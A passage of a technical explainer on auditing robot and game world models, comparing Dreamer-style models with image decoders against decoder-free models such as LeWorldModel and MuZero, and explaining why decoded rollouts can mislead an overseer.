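# Auditing world models with and without image decoders

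## What the two kinds of world model are and what their planners read

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change under given actions. An agent can test actions on the model before taking them, which saves real-world trial and error and prevents some damage. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world in their minds. Researchers now apply the term to robot controllers, game-playing agents and video generators, and they disagree about whether a world model should learn to produce images.

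Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that models should predict in an abstract space and never redraw the scene, because predicting pixels wastes capacity on light and texture. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to trace what a compressed representation has lost. This matters to auditors because models in the Dreamer family include a network that turns their internal states into images, whereas models such as LeWorldModel provide only lists of numbers. How useful the images are as evidence depends on how the model acquired its internal states and on what the part that chooses actions takes as input.

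### The parts, in a robot arm and a block

Take a robot arm at a table, a block in front of it and a camera overhead. The arm has to push the block onto a mark. (A close relative of this task, Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, is a common robotics benchmark.)

The *encoder* is the network that turns the camera image into a *latent state*, the list of numbers with which the world model represents the situation. Work on joint-embedding models calls this an embedding. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the encoder compresses a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent state of 192 numbers. The *predictor*, also called the dynamics model, computes the next latent state from the present one and an action, here a push. Running the predictor repeatedly on its own output, with a new push each time, produces an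 *imagined rollout*, a sequence of future latent states for a sequence of actions, without any new camera image. The *planner* uses these components to choose actions. It may be a search that compares many sequences of pushes, or a policy (a network that maps states to actions) that learned from imagined rollouts.

A *decoder* turns a latent state back into an image. Engineers train a *built-in decoder* together with the world model, so its errors shape the latent state. They fit a *post-hoc decoder* to a world model that is already trained and frozen. A *decoder-free model* learns without reconstructing its observations. The best-known family is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which trains its predictor to match the encoder's latent state for the next image.

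### How Dreamer learns its latent state

Dreamer is the standard example of a world model with a built-in decoder. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state $s_t$ at time $t$ consists of $h_t$, a memory that a recurrent network computes from the previous state and action, and $z_t$, a set of discrete codes that the encoder draws after it receives the current image $x_t$. Each step therefore has two probability distributions over the same codes. The predictor computes $p_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the image arrives, and the encoder computes $q_t$ using the image.

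Training minimizes one sum over the steps of recorded experience:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(x_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid s_t)+\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t]\big)+0.1\,\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)]\big)\Big]$$

- The image term, $-\ln p(x_t\mid s_t)$, grows as the decoder's picture departs from the camera image. If the decoder draws the block three centimetres from its real place, the pixels are wrong in both places and both add to the loss.
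- The reward term, $-\ln p(r_t\mid s_t)$, grows when a small network misjudges the reward $r_t$ from the latent state. In the example the reward might be 1 when the block sits on the mark and 0 otherwise.
- The continuation term, $-\ln p(c_t\mid s_t)$, does the same for a flag that marks whether the episode goes on. It might switch to 0 when the block drops off the table.
- The two KL terms compare prediction with inference. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they coincide.

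The two KL terms have the same form but train different networks. In each, sg ("stop-gradient") marks the part that is treated as fixed during training. Fixing $q_t$ trains the predictor to match what the encoder infers, while fixing $p_t$ trains the encoder to produce codes that the predictor can predict. The encoder's term has a tenth of the weight, because an encoder under strong pressure to be predictable may drop detail. The $\max(1,\cdot)$ switches each term off once its divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training focuses on the other terms.

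Only the image term in the DreamerV3 loss refers to pixels. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) writes this term separately, removes it along with the decoder, and replaces it with another objective, leaving the other terms unchanged. That the image term can be removed without changing the others matters for what the planner takes as input, discussed below.

### Learning without a decoder, and collapse

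LeWorldModel, a JEPA, has two networks and two terms. The encoder is a small vision transformer of about 5 million parameters. The predictor, another transformer of about 10 million, takes the latent states of up to three recent frames with the actions and outputs the next one. There is no reward anywhere; the training data are recordings of images and actions, good or bad. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

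where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted latent state, $z_{t+1}$ is what the encoder makes of the image that actually came next, and $Z$ is the batch of latent states in hand.

Training on the first term alone would make the model useless. If the encoder maps every image to the same 192 zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros to bring the squared error to zero. The latent state is then the same whether the block is on the mark, on the floor or absent. Researchers call this *collapse*. It can happen in a JEPA because the encoder also produces the prediction target, so training can lower the error by changing the target.

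Reconstruction prevents that because its target is a camera image, which changing the network's weights cannot alter. If Dreamer's codes carried nothing about the image, the KL terms would be satisfied, but the decoder would have only the memory of past actions. It might place the arm roughly right, but without the block's starting position it could at best produce a blur over all the usual places, and the image term would be large. *MuDreamer* (2024), another attempt to do without the decoder, says that with a pixel loss, all information about the observation has to pass through the hidden state.

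A trained network of limited size may not keep everything in the image. The image term adds up errors over pixels, and in a 64-by-64 image, a block four pixels square covers only 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4 per cent. Morihira and colleagues argue that large, irrelevant areas such as the background dominate the signal at the expense of small objects that the task depends on. Reconstruction therefore rules out a constant latent state, but still allows one that represents the table accurately and omits the block.

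The second term of LeWorldModel's loss, SIGReg (Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer), is meant to prevent collapse. It projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions, uses the Epps–Pulley test to measure how far the values in each direction depart from a standard bell curve, and averages the results to get the penalty. A collapsed encoder would be penalized heavily because its values would form a single spike in every direction. Testing projections is justified by the Cramér–Wold theorem, which shows that if the projections of two distributions match in all directions, the full distributions match too. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 by default, and Maes and colleagues report that planning suffers badly only when it is raised to 0.5, where the regularizer outweighs the prediction term.

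SIGReg requires latent states to vary but doesn't specify what should vary, and neither term of the loss is specific to the block. The latent state plausibly encodes the block because the block's movements help make the next state predictable and distinct. This ties the latent state to the block less strongly than a pixel target would, because the block appears in the target image.

Other systems use different defences against collapse. DINO-WM, an earlier system, keeps a pretrained image encoder frozen, so the prediction target cannot change during training. PLDM trains end to end like LeWorldModel but needs seven loss terms. In R2-Dreamer, Morihira and colleagues compare features from the image encoder with features from the latent state, and require matching features to correlate fully and all other pairs not to correlate at all, which a constant output cannot satisfy. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026)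 has the memory state predict the next continuous representation of the image. An auditor who reads "decoder-free" on a model card should ask which of these methods the model uses, since each affects what the latent state keeps in a different way.

### What Dreamer's planner reads

Dreamer's planner has two networks, which both take $s_t$ as input. The actor outputs actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state. During training, the encoder turns a stored camera image into a latent state. The actor picks a push, the predictor computes the next latent state, and the reward and continuation networks score it. This cycle repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps without using the decoder, and the critic estimates the reward beyond the horizon. Training then shifts the actor toward pushes that led to higher totals.

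When the arm is operating, the agent does not use imagined rollouts to choose its actions. Hafner and colleagues sample actions directly from the actor, without lookahead. The camera image updates the latent state, and the actor maps that state to a push. Anyone who decodes an imagined rollout at that moment therefore sees a future that the agent did not compute when choosing its action. Such rollouts shaped the actor only earlier, during training.

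R2-Dreamer uses DreamerV3's actor and critic unchanged, and they work without a decoder. In the Dreamer variants that *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares, the actor and critic losses on imagined rollouts do not directly update the world model, because they use detached copies of the latent state.

The newest version, Dreamer 4, keeps the principle but changes the architecture. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a tokenizer, which compresses video frames, and a dynamics model, which predicts the compressed frames. *CausalDreamer* (2026), which builds on a model with the same recipe, explains that the tokenizer is trained first and then frozen. The networks for reward and action take their input from separate "agent tokens". These draw on all the other tokens, but no other token draws on them, so that the task cannot influence the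 predicted frames. Whatever the agent tokens compute therefore has no effect on the decoded frames.

### How LeWorldModel plans

LeWorldModel has no actor and runs a new search each time it plans. Its goal is a photograph of the block on its mark. It searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which optimizes by repeated sampling.

1. The encoder turns the present camera image and the goal photograph into two latent states, $\hat z_1$ and $z_g$.
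2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a bell curve centred on zero.
3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward to a final latent state $\hat z_H$.
4. Each sequence receives a cost, the squared distance $\|\hat z_H-z_g\|^2$.
5. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences and moves the bell curve to their mean and spread. If most of the 30 push to the right, the next 300 will mostly push to the right.
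6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, up to 30 times on Push-T and 10 times on the other tasks, and the mean of the last bell curve becomes the plan.

The horizon is 5 predictor steps, and each step covers 5 actions of the arm, so a plan is 25 actions long. In these experiments the arm carries out the whole plan before the camera takes a new image and the search starts again, though a planner can also restart the search after only the first few actions. This *replanning*, or model predictive control, is meant to stop prediction errors from piling up. One planning round on Push-T can involve 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predicted latent states without producing an image. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also settle on a plan that is only locally good.

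This planner reads only the cost formula, which includes the last latent state of the rollout but none of the earlier ones. If the predicted path sweeps a cup off the table on the way to a good final state, the cost reflects this only to the extent that the missing cup changes the final distance. The formula also computes that distance over all 192 numbers at once, without weighting the block differently from the arm or the lighting.

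### Planners that read reward and value

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is a decoder-free model for continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. It is trained to predict the next latent state (as a JEPA is), the reward, and the value, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. Predicting reward helps keep the latent state from collapsing because reward, like an image, comes from outside the network, though one number per step carries far less information than an image. For image input, TD-MPC2 also relies on data augmentation, typically small random shifts of the image, to guard against collapse.

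Its planner samples action sequences and refines them in much the same manner as the cross-entropy method, with a weighted average. In place of a distance to a goal it maximizes

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H),$$

the predicted rewards $R$ along the rollout plus a predicted value $Q$ for whatever follows its end, with later amounts discounted by $\gamma$. It carries out one action and replans, starting from the previous solution moved along by one step. A learned policy contributes some of the candidates. So the planner reads a single number per candidate, and two futures that would look nothing alike on a screen are interchangeable to it if their totals agree.

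*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which goes further by training its encoder and predictor only on reward, value and policy (the probability of each move). The training loss has no pixel term and doesn't require the predicted latent state to match the encoder's latent state for the real next observation. In the paper's words, the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". At each move, a tree search explores possible action sequences, guided by the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities. The agent then picks among actions in proportion to how often the search visited them. Each search ran 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari.

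That sentence has a theory behind it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, the one-step calculation at the heart of value-based planning:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

This is the expected reward for the action $A$ that policy $\pi$ takes in state $s$, plus the discounted value $v$ of the state $S'$ that follows. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same result in every such calculation, even if they differ in everything else. For example, if a cup is on the table next to the block but out of the way, and the reward depends only on the block, then a model in which the cup vanishes at the first push is value equivalent to a perfect one. Planning with it works just as well, and inspecting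 its latent state may not reveal a cup.

Grimm and colleagues also work out how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the block has 100 possible positions, the arm has four possible pushes, and the rewards are known. A full table of transition probabilities then has 39,600 free numbers. If a model has to give correct updates for 50 independent value functions under four policies that together determine the effect of every push, their bound allows as many as 20,000 dimensions of the table to remain undetermined. The model is forced to match the true one only when there are 100 independent value functions. MuZero's training is related to a looser version of the principle, which requires only that a model arrive at the true value function of each policy in the set. Such a model may get one-step updates of other functions wrong. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes a later result by Grimm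 and colleagues that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in this looser sense.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) adds a decoder to MuZero so that it can produce images. For Atari, it raises the weight of the decoder's loss to 25 so that the decoder learns the more complex screens. The paper trains the decoder together with the rest of the model and adds a loss term for consistency between states, so what the images show may not apply to a MuZero trained in the ordinary way.

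### When the planner does read the picture

In some systems, the policy uses images decoded from the world model's predictions. IRIS, described in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), compresses frames into discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. A decoder reconstructs an image from these tokens, and the policy takes that image as input, so faults in the decoder affect what the policy receives.

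*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) presents DIAMOND, a world model that doesn't even use tokens. It generates images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps, three in this case. The model receives the last four frames and actions and generates the next frame, which then becomes one of the four used to generate the following frame. The generated frame is itself the state that the model carries forward. The model has no hidden state that lasts from one frame to the next, so it needs no decoder to turn a hidden state into an image. In a version trained on the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a player who walks up to a wall and turns round may see a different weapon or a new piece of map, because the model doesn't store anything that has left the recent frames.

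Even here, the action depends on more than the current frame. DIAMOND's policy and value network passes each frame through an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory, so two identical frames can lead to different actions. A separate network with its own LSTM predicts rewards and the end of the episode. Experiments are needed to determine which component carries a given piece of information forward, and a later section discusses them.

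| System | Training target | What the planner reads | Does an image exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Pixels, reward, continuation, agreement of predicted and inferred state | Latent state, through actor and critic | Yes, from a built-in decoder outside the planning loop |
| Dreamer 4 | Masked video frames first; then the compressed frames, reward and actions | Agent tokens | Yes, from the tokenizer's decoder |
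| R2-Dreamer | As DreamerV3, with correlation between latent state and image features in place of pixels | Latent state, through the same actor and critic | No |
| LeWorldModel | Next latent state, plus a bell-curve spread | Distance from the last predicted latent state to the goal's | Only with a post-hoc decoder |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | Predicted rewards and a final value | No |
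| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Predicted reward, value and policy | No |
| IRIS | Pixels, then next tokens, reward and episode end | Decoded image | Yes, and the policy reads it |
| DIAMOND | Next frame; reward and episode end in a separate network | Generated frames, plus the policy's own memory | Yes, and it is the state carried forward |

### Three questions for an audit

Suppose an inspector watches a decoded rollout in which the arm pushes the block onto the mark. Three independent conditions must hold for the rollout to show what the agent is about to do and why. *Model accuracy* is how well the latent state and its rollouts track the real situation. *Decoder fidelity* is how well the decoded image shows what the latent state contains, with nothing added or left out. *Decision relevance* is how much the planner's choice depends on what the image shows.

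A world model can predict the wrong outcome even when its decoder displays that prediction correctly. Suppose someone has swapped the wooden block for a steel one of the same colour. The model predicts that a push will slide the block ten centimetres, when it will really move it four. The planner chooses the push because of this prediction, and the decoder draws the block at ten centimetres, where the latent state has it. The image looks reasonable despite the error. A planner that searches can make this worse because it picks the action sequences that score best, and those may be the ones whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, found that searching over raw actions with LeWorldModel failed on their small sets of human demonstrations. For Push-T they had 206 demonstrations, compared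 with 20,000 episodes in the original work. They hypothesize that the search optimized for futures that existed only because of the model's errors.

Decoder fidelity fails if, for example, the block lies at an angle of 30 degrees but the decoder, trained mostly on straight blocks, draws it straight. The latent state still holds the angle, and the rollouts get both angle and position right. The task requires only that the block reach the mark, at any angle, and the planner relies on the position, which the picture shows correctly. An inspector would wrongly conclude that the model has lost track of rotation. The usual check is a *probe*, a small model trained to read one fact, such as the angle, from the frozen latent state. A decoder can also make the opposite error and draw a crisp block edge that it learned from typical scenes but that the latent state doesn't specify. *A Definition and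 Roadmap for World Models* notes that a model may infer a compact state good enough for decisions but render it poorly, and that a video generator may produce striking futures but be unreliable for control.

Decision relevance is the easiest of the three to take for granted. Suppose the block started in the same place in every training episode, and Dreamer's actor learned a fixed sweep to the right. If the block now lies to the left, the latent state and the decoder can both place it correctly, and the arm will still sweep right. LeWorldModel's planner could fail differently. Suppose one plan puts the arm exactly where the goal photograph has it but leaves the block four centimetres short, at a cost of 2.0, while another puts the block in place but leaves the arm out of position, at a cost of 3.5. The search picks the first plan. Both rollouts may be accurate and both sets of frames faithful,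 but the choice depended on the arm in the picture and hardly at all on the block. Relevance therefore has to be established for each thing an image shows, and looking at frames can't establish it. That requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the latent state made to see what changes downstream. For example, an auditor could move the block in the latent state, leave everything else alone, and check whether the planner picks a different push.

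## Reading the images of a model trained to reconstruct

A Dreamer-style model comes with a decoder, so an overseer can turn its predictions into pictures without further training. In the standard procedure, called *open-loop* prediction, the model receives real images up to some moment, and then the predictor runs on its own output. Hafner and colleagues illustrate DreamerV3 this way on a maze and a four-legged robot, with 5 real images followed by 45 predicted frames.

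### How to produce the frames

For the arm and the block, the steps are these.

1. Choose a recording that the model did not train on, with both the camera images and the pushes.
2. Feed in the first images. At each step the encoder draws the codes $z_t$ from $q_t$, and the memory $h_t$ updates. Decode these states as well, since they show what the decoder can do when the latent state comes straight from a real image.
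3. Stop the images. From here on, draw $z_t$ from the predictor's distribution $p_t$, and update the memory with that draw and the next push.
4. Take the pushes from the recording if the result is to stand beside real frames. To ask what would happen if the arm pushed left, supply those pushes instead, but then there are no real frames to compare unless someone carries the pushes out.
5. Decode every state.
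6. Go back to the last real image and repeat with other random seeds and the same pushes. (If the actor picks the pushes inside each rollout, the samples differ in their actions as well as their outcomes, and the two are hard to tell apart.)
7. Put the real frames in the top row, the samples beneath them, and number the frames.

The number of real images in step 2 limits what a rollout can contain. With only five, the model has to guess if it shows an object that left the view twenty frames earlier. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 64 real frames to DreamerV3 before its predictions begin. Errors accumulate over a rollout, so the frame numbers matter. In one of the paper's examples, STORM, a relative of Dreamer that uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network, predicts frames of the platform game CoinRun. The predicted terrain is 72.2 per cent accurate at the fifth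 predicted frame and 61.3 per cent accurate eight frames later.

Auditors may also want to check which part of the latent state the decoder reads. DreamerV3's decoder reads both $h_t$ and $z_t$, as the actor does. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent of the same lineage whose actor reads both parts but whose decoder reads only $z_t$. If the arm hides the block from the camera, the block's position can remain in the memory, $h_t$, and influence the next action without appearing in the decoded image.

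### What an overseer can read off them

The frames show where the model places the block at each step, whether the arm touches it, and where it ends up. For most world models, pictures are the only convenient source of this information. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers that implement world models and found only six with a runtime interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters.

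Short clips can mislead an overseer about outcomes. *Dream to Remember* (2026) compares imagined trajectories with real ones for two world models. DreamerV2's imagined trajectories, on a simulated desk and a physical robot, follow the real course of the task fairly closely. On tasks that are new to it, A2World produces plausible transitions but often doesn't produce a complete, successful trajectory. An overseer who watched only a second or two of A2World's output could easily miss these failures.

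A single sampled future also doesn't show the alternatives. Suppose the block falls off the table in one in ten of the model's futures. One decoded rollout will look harmless nine times out of ten, and ten rollouts will all look harmless 35 per cent of the time. An overseer needs 29 rollouts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, or 299 if the block falls in only one in a hundred futures. A few rollouts are enough to reveal a common alternative, but rare accidents need a script that counts falls over hundreds of rollouts.

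Some of the variation between samples arises because Hafner and colleagues mix 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the predictor's output to keep training stable, so no code is ever certain. With 32 codes per state, the usual number in DreamerV2, more than a quarter of all steps contain at least one code from the uniform part, and a 45-frame rollout contains about 14 such codes. If an object flickers for one frame, the overseer can rerun the rollout with the most probable code at every step and see whether the flicker goes away.

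### Why small things go faint

DreamerV3's decoder trains on squared error, summed over pixels. Take a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and an object of 2 by 2 pixels. The object fills 4 of 4,096 pixels. If it differs from its background by the full range (a contrast of 1), then leaving it out costs

$$4\times 1^2=4,$$

while an error of 0.1 in every pixel, say a slightly wrong brightness for the whole scene, costs

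$$4{,}096\times 0.1^2\approx 41.$$

Correcting the brightness reduces the reconstruction loss ten times as much as adding the object. Even a brightness error of about 3 per cent raises the loss as much as leaving the object out entirely. At a contrast of 0.3, leaving it out adds only 0.36 to the loss.

The encoder's KL term has the opposite effect, because it penalizes information that the predictor did not predict. A 2-by-2 object can sit in 63 × 63 = 3,969 places. If the predictor treats them all as equally likely, encoding the right one adds ln 3,969, or about 8.3 nats, which at a weight of 0.1 is 0.83 units of loss. If one unit of squared error counts as one unit of loss, encoding the object is worthwhile at contrast 1, where it reduces the error by 4, but not at contrast 0.3, where it reduces the error by only 0.36. Encoding an object that lies still or moves steadily adds almost no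 loss, since the predictor already predicts its position. The model is therefore most likely to omit objects that are small, pale and erratic, so it is more likely to omit a loose screw rolling across the table than the block. Hafner and colleagues chose the small weight and the 1-nat threshold as a compromise between complex 3D scenes, whose irrelevant detail calls for strong pressure to simplify, and games in which individual pixels may matter.

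The 1-nat threshold can also leave errors in the predictor uncorrected. Suppose the encoder places the block on the left, while the predictor assigns equal probability to left and right. The divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the rest of the prediction is right, the total stays below the threshold and the KL terms do nothing to correct the predictor. Sampled rollouts will then differ on the block's position, which the model might have learned to predict.

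If the reward depends on a small object, the reward term can preserve information about it in the latent state, but it does not train the decoder to draw the object clearly. A faint or missing object in the image is therefore weak evidence that the planner lacks that information, and finding out requires probing the latent state.

The pixel loss has blind spots, but it supplies much of what an agent uses. *Dreamer-CDP* reports that removing this loss without replacing it reduced the score on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft, to 3.2 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for DreamerV3.

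### Blur, and what sampling does to it

Suppose the small object at contrast 1 is equally likely to end up on the left or on the right, and the decoder cannot tell which. If it draws the object on the left, the squared error is 0 half the time and 8 the other half, four from the pixels where the object is missing and four from the pixels where it was wrongly drawn, so the average is 4. Leaving the object out also gives an error of 4. Drawing it at half strength in both places gives an error of 2, the lowest of the three, so training on squared error teaches the decoder to draw two faint copies. With ten equally likely places, the picture with the lowest average error has ten copies at a tenth of full strength, which a viewer would mistake for an empty table.

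Alonso and colleagues show the effect in the Atari game *Boxing*. When their model DIAMOND generates a frame in a single denoising step, the opponent, whose moves are unpredictable, is blurred across its possible positions. The agent's own boxer stays sharp because the model receives the agent's actions. With several denoising steps, the model places the opponent in one of these positions, and both boxers are sharp. Alonso and colleagues therefore use three steps.

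Sampling removes the blur, but a single frame then no longer shows that the outcome was uncertain. Dreamer also samples, at the level of the codes. If the codes determine whether the block goes left or right, every rollout is sharp, and the uncertainty is visible only when comparing rollouts with different seeds. Blur within one rollout then indicates detail that the codes leave unspecified. Kotb and colleagues decode eight context frames before the predicted ones, and the encoder receives the real image for each context frame. Any blur in the context frames therefore comes from the limits of the encoder and decoder, not from the rollout. This distinction matters even more for decoders fitted afterwards.

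Overseers should be careful when using pixel error as a score. In the left-or-right example, the blurred picture has an expected error of 2 and a crisp random sample has an expected error of 4, even though only the crisp sample shows a possible future.

### A plausible picture from a poor state

During training, Dreamer's decoder receives only states whose codes the encoder computed from real images. In a rollout, the predictor supplies the codes, and after dozens of steps they may form combinations that no camera image ever produced. The decoder still outputs an image of a typical table, arm and block, because the loss doesn't train it to flag unfamiliar states.

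Wang and colleagues report that across generative world models, objects appear or vanish without cause, geometry drifts, and contacts defy physical intuition. They attribute these faults to the models sampling likely visual patterns instead of solving equations of motion. In DIAMOND's version of *Counter-Strike*, for example, each frame looks fine, but a player can jump again in mid-air because the recordings contain too few repeated jumps for the model to learn that the second one should do nothing.

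A model's predicted images can also show success when the actions would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested video-generating robot models, which differ from Dreamer but pose the same problem for anyone interpreting their images. They took successful action sequences for moving a cup, altered them (by releasing the cup too early, for example), and ran the altered versions on a physical arm to confirm which ones failed. A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted an ending closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure in 27 of 30 failing sequences. Including executed variants, both failures and successes, in the fine-tuning data reduced this to 10 of 30. A decoded rollout may therefore end with the block on its mark because the training data rarely contained any other ending.

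### Small details in Atari

Alonso and colleagues offered evidence in 2024 that losing small details affects agents as well as auditors. They trained DIAMOND and IRIS, whose policy reads decoded images, on the same 100,000 frames per game and compared the imagined frames. In IRIS's version of *Asterix*, an enemy turns into a reward, then back into an enemy, then into a reward again over successive frames. In *Breakout* the bricks and the score are inconsistent, and in *Road Runner* the small blue dots that earn points appear and disappear. DIAMOND's frames had none of these faults, and in *Breakout* the displayed score rose by 7 when the ball broke a red brick. Only a few pixels are wrong in each case, but an agent that trains on such frames gets contradictory information about what to chase and what to avoid.

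The scores come from agents that had about two hours of play in each game:

| Game | IRIS | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 20,673 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 649 | 20 |
| Hero | 7,037 | 11,161 | 5,622 |

DIAMOND's advantage in the first three games fits the explanation that visual detail helps the agent. Alonso and colleagues attribute the advantage to the world model, since DIAMOND and IRIS train similar agents and DIAMOND needs less computation per frame. But the two world models differ in much more than visual detail, and the published frame comparison does not include DreamerV3. *Bank Heist* and *Hero* show that sharper frames do not guarantee better performance. STORM, which also works from compact codes, nearly matched DIAMOND's interquartile mean over all 26 games (0.636 against 0.641,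 where 1 is human level).

Kotb and colleagues have since run a cleaner test of one part of the question, the capacity of the latent state. Their robot agent uses 64 codes instead of the usual 32 and takes in camera images at full resolution. With 64 codes, it completed an average of 2.44 instructions in a row out of a possible five, compared with 2.02 with 32 codes. The experiment doesn't show which details the extra codes hold, but it supports the idea that a latent state that is too small loses information the agent needs.

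### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, from 2025, is much larger than DreamerV3. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, its tokenizer's encoder cuts a Minecraft frame of 640 by 360 pixels into patches and compresses them into 8,192 numbers, roughly one for every 84 colour values. The decoder rebuilds the frame from these numbers. The training loss is squared error plus a fifth of LPIPS, which compares images by the features a pretrained vision network extracts from them. LPIPS penalizes blur more heavily than squared error does.

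During this training, the developers hide a random share of each image's patches from the encoder, from 0 to 90 per cent, and the decoder has to reconstruct the whole image. They found that this made generated videos more spatially consistent. It also complicates an audit, because the tokenizer is trained to fill gaps with whatever fits the surroundings. Both the encoder and the decoder can also use earlier frames, so a decoded frame may depend on more than the current representation.

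The dynamics model generates each new frame's representation in four denoising steps. Half of the sequences used in the later training stage show a task being accomplished, and the developers exclude these from the dynamics loss "to avoid optimistic generations".

Human players attempted 16 tasks inside the model with mouse and keyboard, such as building a three-by-three wall from planks. They completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, and none in Lucid, another one. Oasis would show a few placed blocks correctly and then fill in a large structure that nobody had built. This kind of test is more informative than watching replays because players can choose actions that the recordings do not contain, though 16 tasks is a small number. The developers also trained a version on robot recordings, and operators could steer its imagined arm to flip a bowl or press a ball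 onto a plate.

Dreamer 4 fails in two ways that an overseer would want to know about. Its context covers 9.6 seconds, so anything out of view for longer can look different when it reappears. The items in the player's inventory are also sometimes unclear or change over time. Inventory icons determine what the player can craft but fill very little of the frame, so we would expect this sort of fault from the pixel arithmetic, although the developers don't trace its cause.

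Fréchet Video Distance, which guided many of the design choices, would be unlikely to catch either fault. It compares the overall statistics of generated and real clips. The developers computed it on clips of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, so an item that changes after five seconds can look normal in every clip.

In July 2026 a team backed by the company Reactor released an open reproduction of the world model but not the agent. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes a browser demo that switches between real and generated frames.

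### Signs that the decoder is misleading its reader

| What the frames look like | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An object is missing even from the decoded context frames | The encoder dropped it, or the decoder doesn't draw it | Paint the object out of the real image, encode both versions, and compare the codes and the decoded pictures |
| Ghosts or smears appear once the real images stop | The codes leave the outcome open | Draw more samples and see whether they separate into distinct outcomes |
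| All samples look alike | The outcome is settled, or the predictor is overconfident | Use a starting point from which real outcomes are known to vary |
| An object changes type, colour or number between frames | The codes hold it too weakly | Count objects automatically in every frame, and do the same for the real recording |
| The picture stays crisp to the end of a long rollout | The decoder is drawing typical scenes from drifting states | Plot the error in object positions against the frame number |
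| Something sits where the camera had no view | The decoder filled a gap | Cover that patch in several real images with different contents and see whether the same thing appears each time |
| The scene differs after a look away | The memory is too short | Look away for longer than the context lasts, then return |
| Nearly every rollout ends well | The training data contained few failures | From one starting point, run actions that are known to succeed and actions that are known to fail |

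The painting-out check is worth running routinely for any object that matters to safety. If the two decoded pictures are the same, an auditor cannot tell from them whether the object is there, however good the frames look. If the codes still differ, the encoder has registered the change, and the object is more likely lost in the decoder.

The check on failures must also include successful actions. On one set of simulated tasks, the repaired model of Xu and colleagues scored only 2.5 per cent of failing sequences as successes, but it also scored 99.4 per cent of successful sequences as failures.

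## Fitting a decoder to a model trained without one

An auditor can get images from a decoder-free model by fitting a decoder to it after training. This requires only the trained encoder and a set of camera images. The world model stays frozen, so it predicts and plans exactly as before. "Decoder-free" therefore describes how the developers trained a model and doesn't limit what an auditor can look at later.

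These images need more careful reading than Dreamer's, because LeWorldModel was trained without a reconstruction error and its 192-number latent state may not hold everything an image shows. A fault in a post-hoc image can come from the latent state, the new decoder or, in a rollout, the predictor, and a single image isn't enough to tell which.

### How to fit one

For the arm and the block, the steps are these.

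1. Freeze the encoder and the predictor, so that the decoder's errors cannot change them.
2. Choose the vector to decode. It should be the one that the predictor rolls forward and the planner compares with the goal.
3. Set aside whole episodes for testing.
4. Encode the remaining frames, and train the decoder to reproduce each frame from its latent state alone.
5. On the test episodes, compare the decoder's error with that of the mean image, a single picture that averages all the training frames.
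6. Decode predicted states only once the decoder has done well on encoded ones.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because an encoder often produces several vectors. In LeWorldModel, the vision transformer outputs a summary vector, which a small network called a projector then turns into the latent state. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) fits decoders to frozen LeWorldModel checkpoints and decodes the vector after the projector, because planning happens there.

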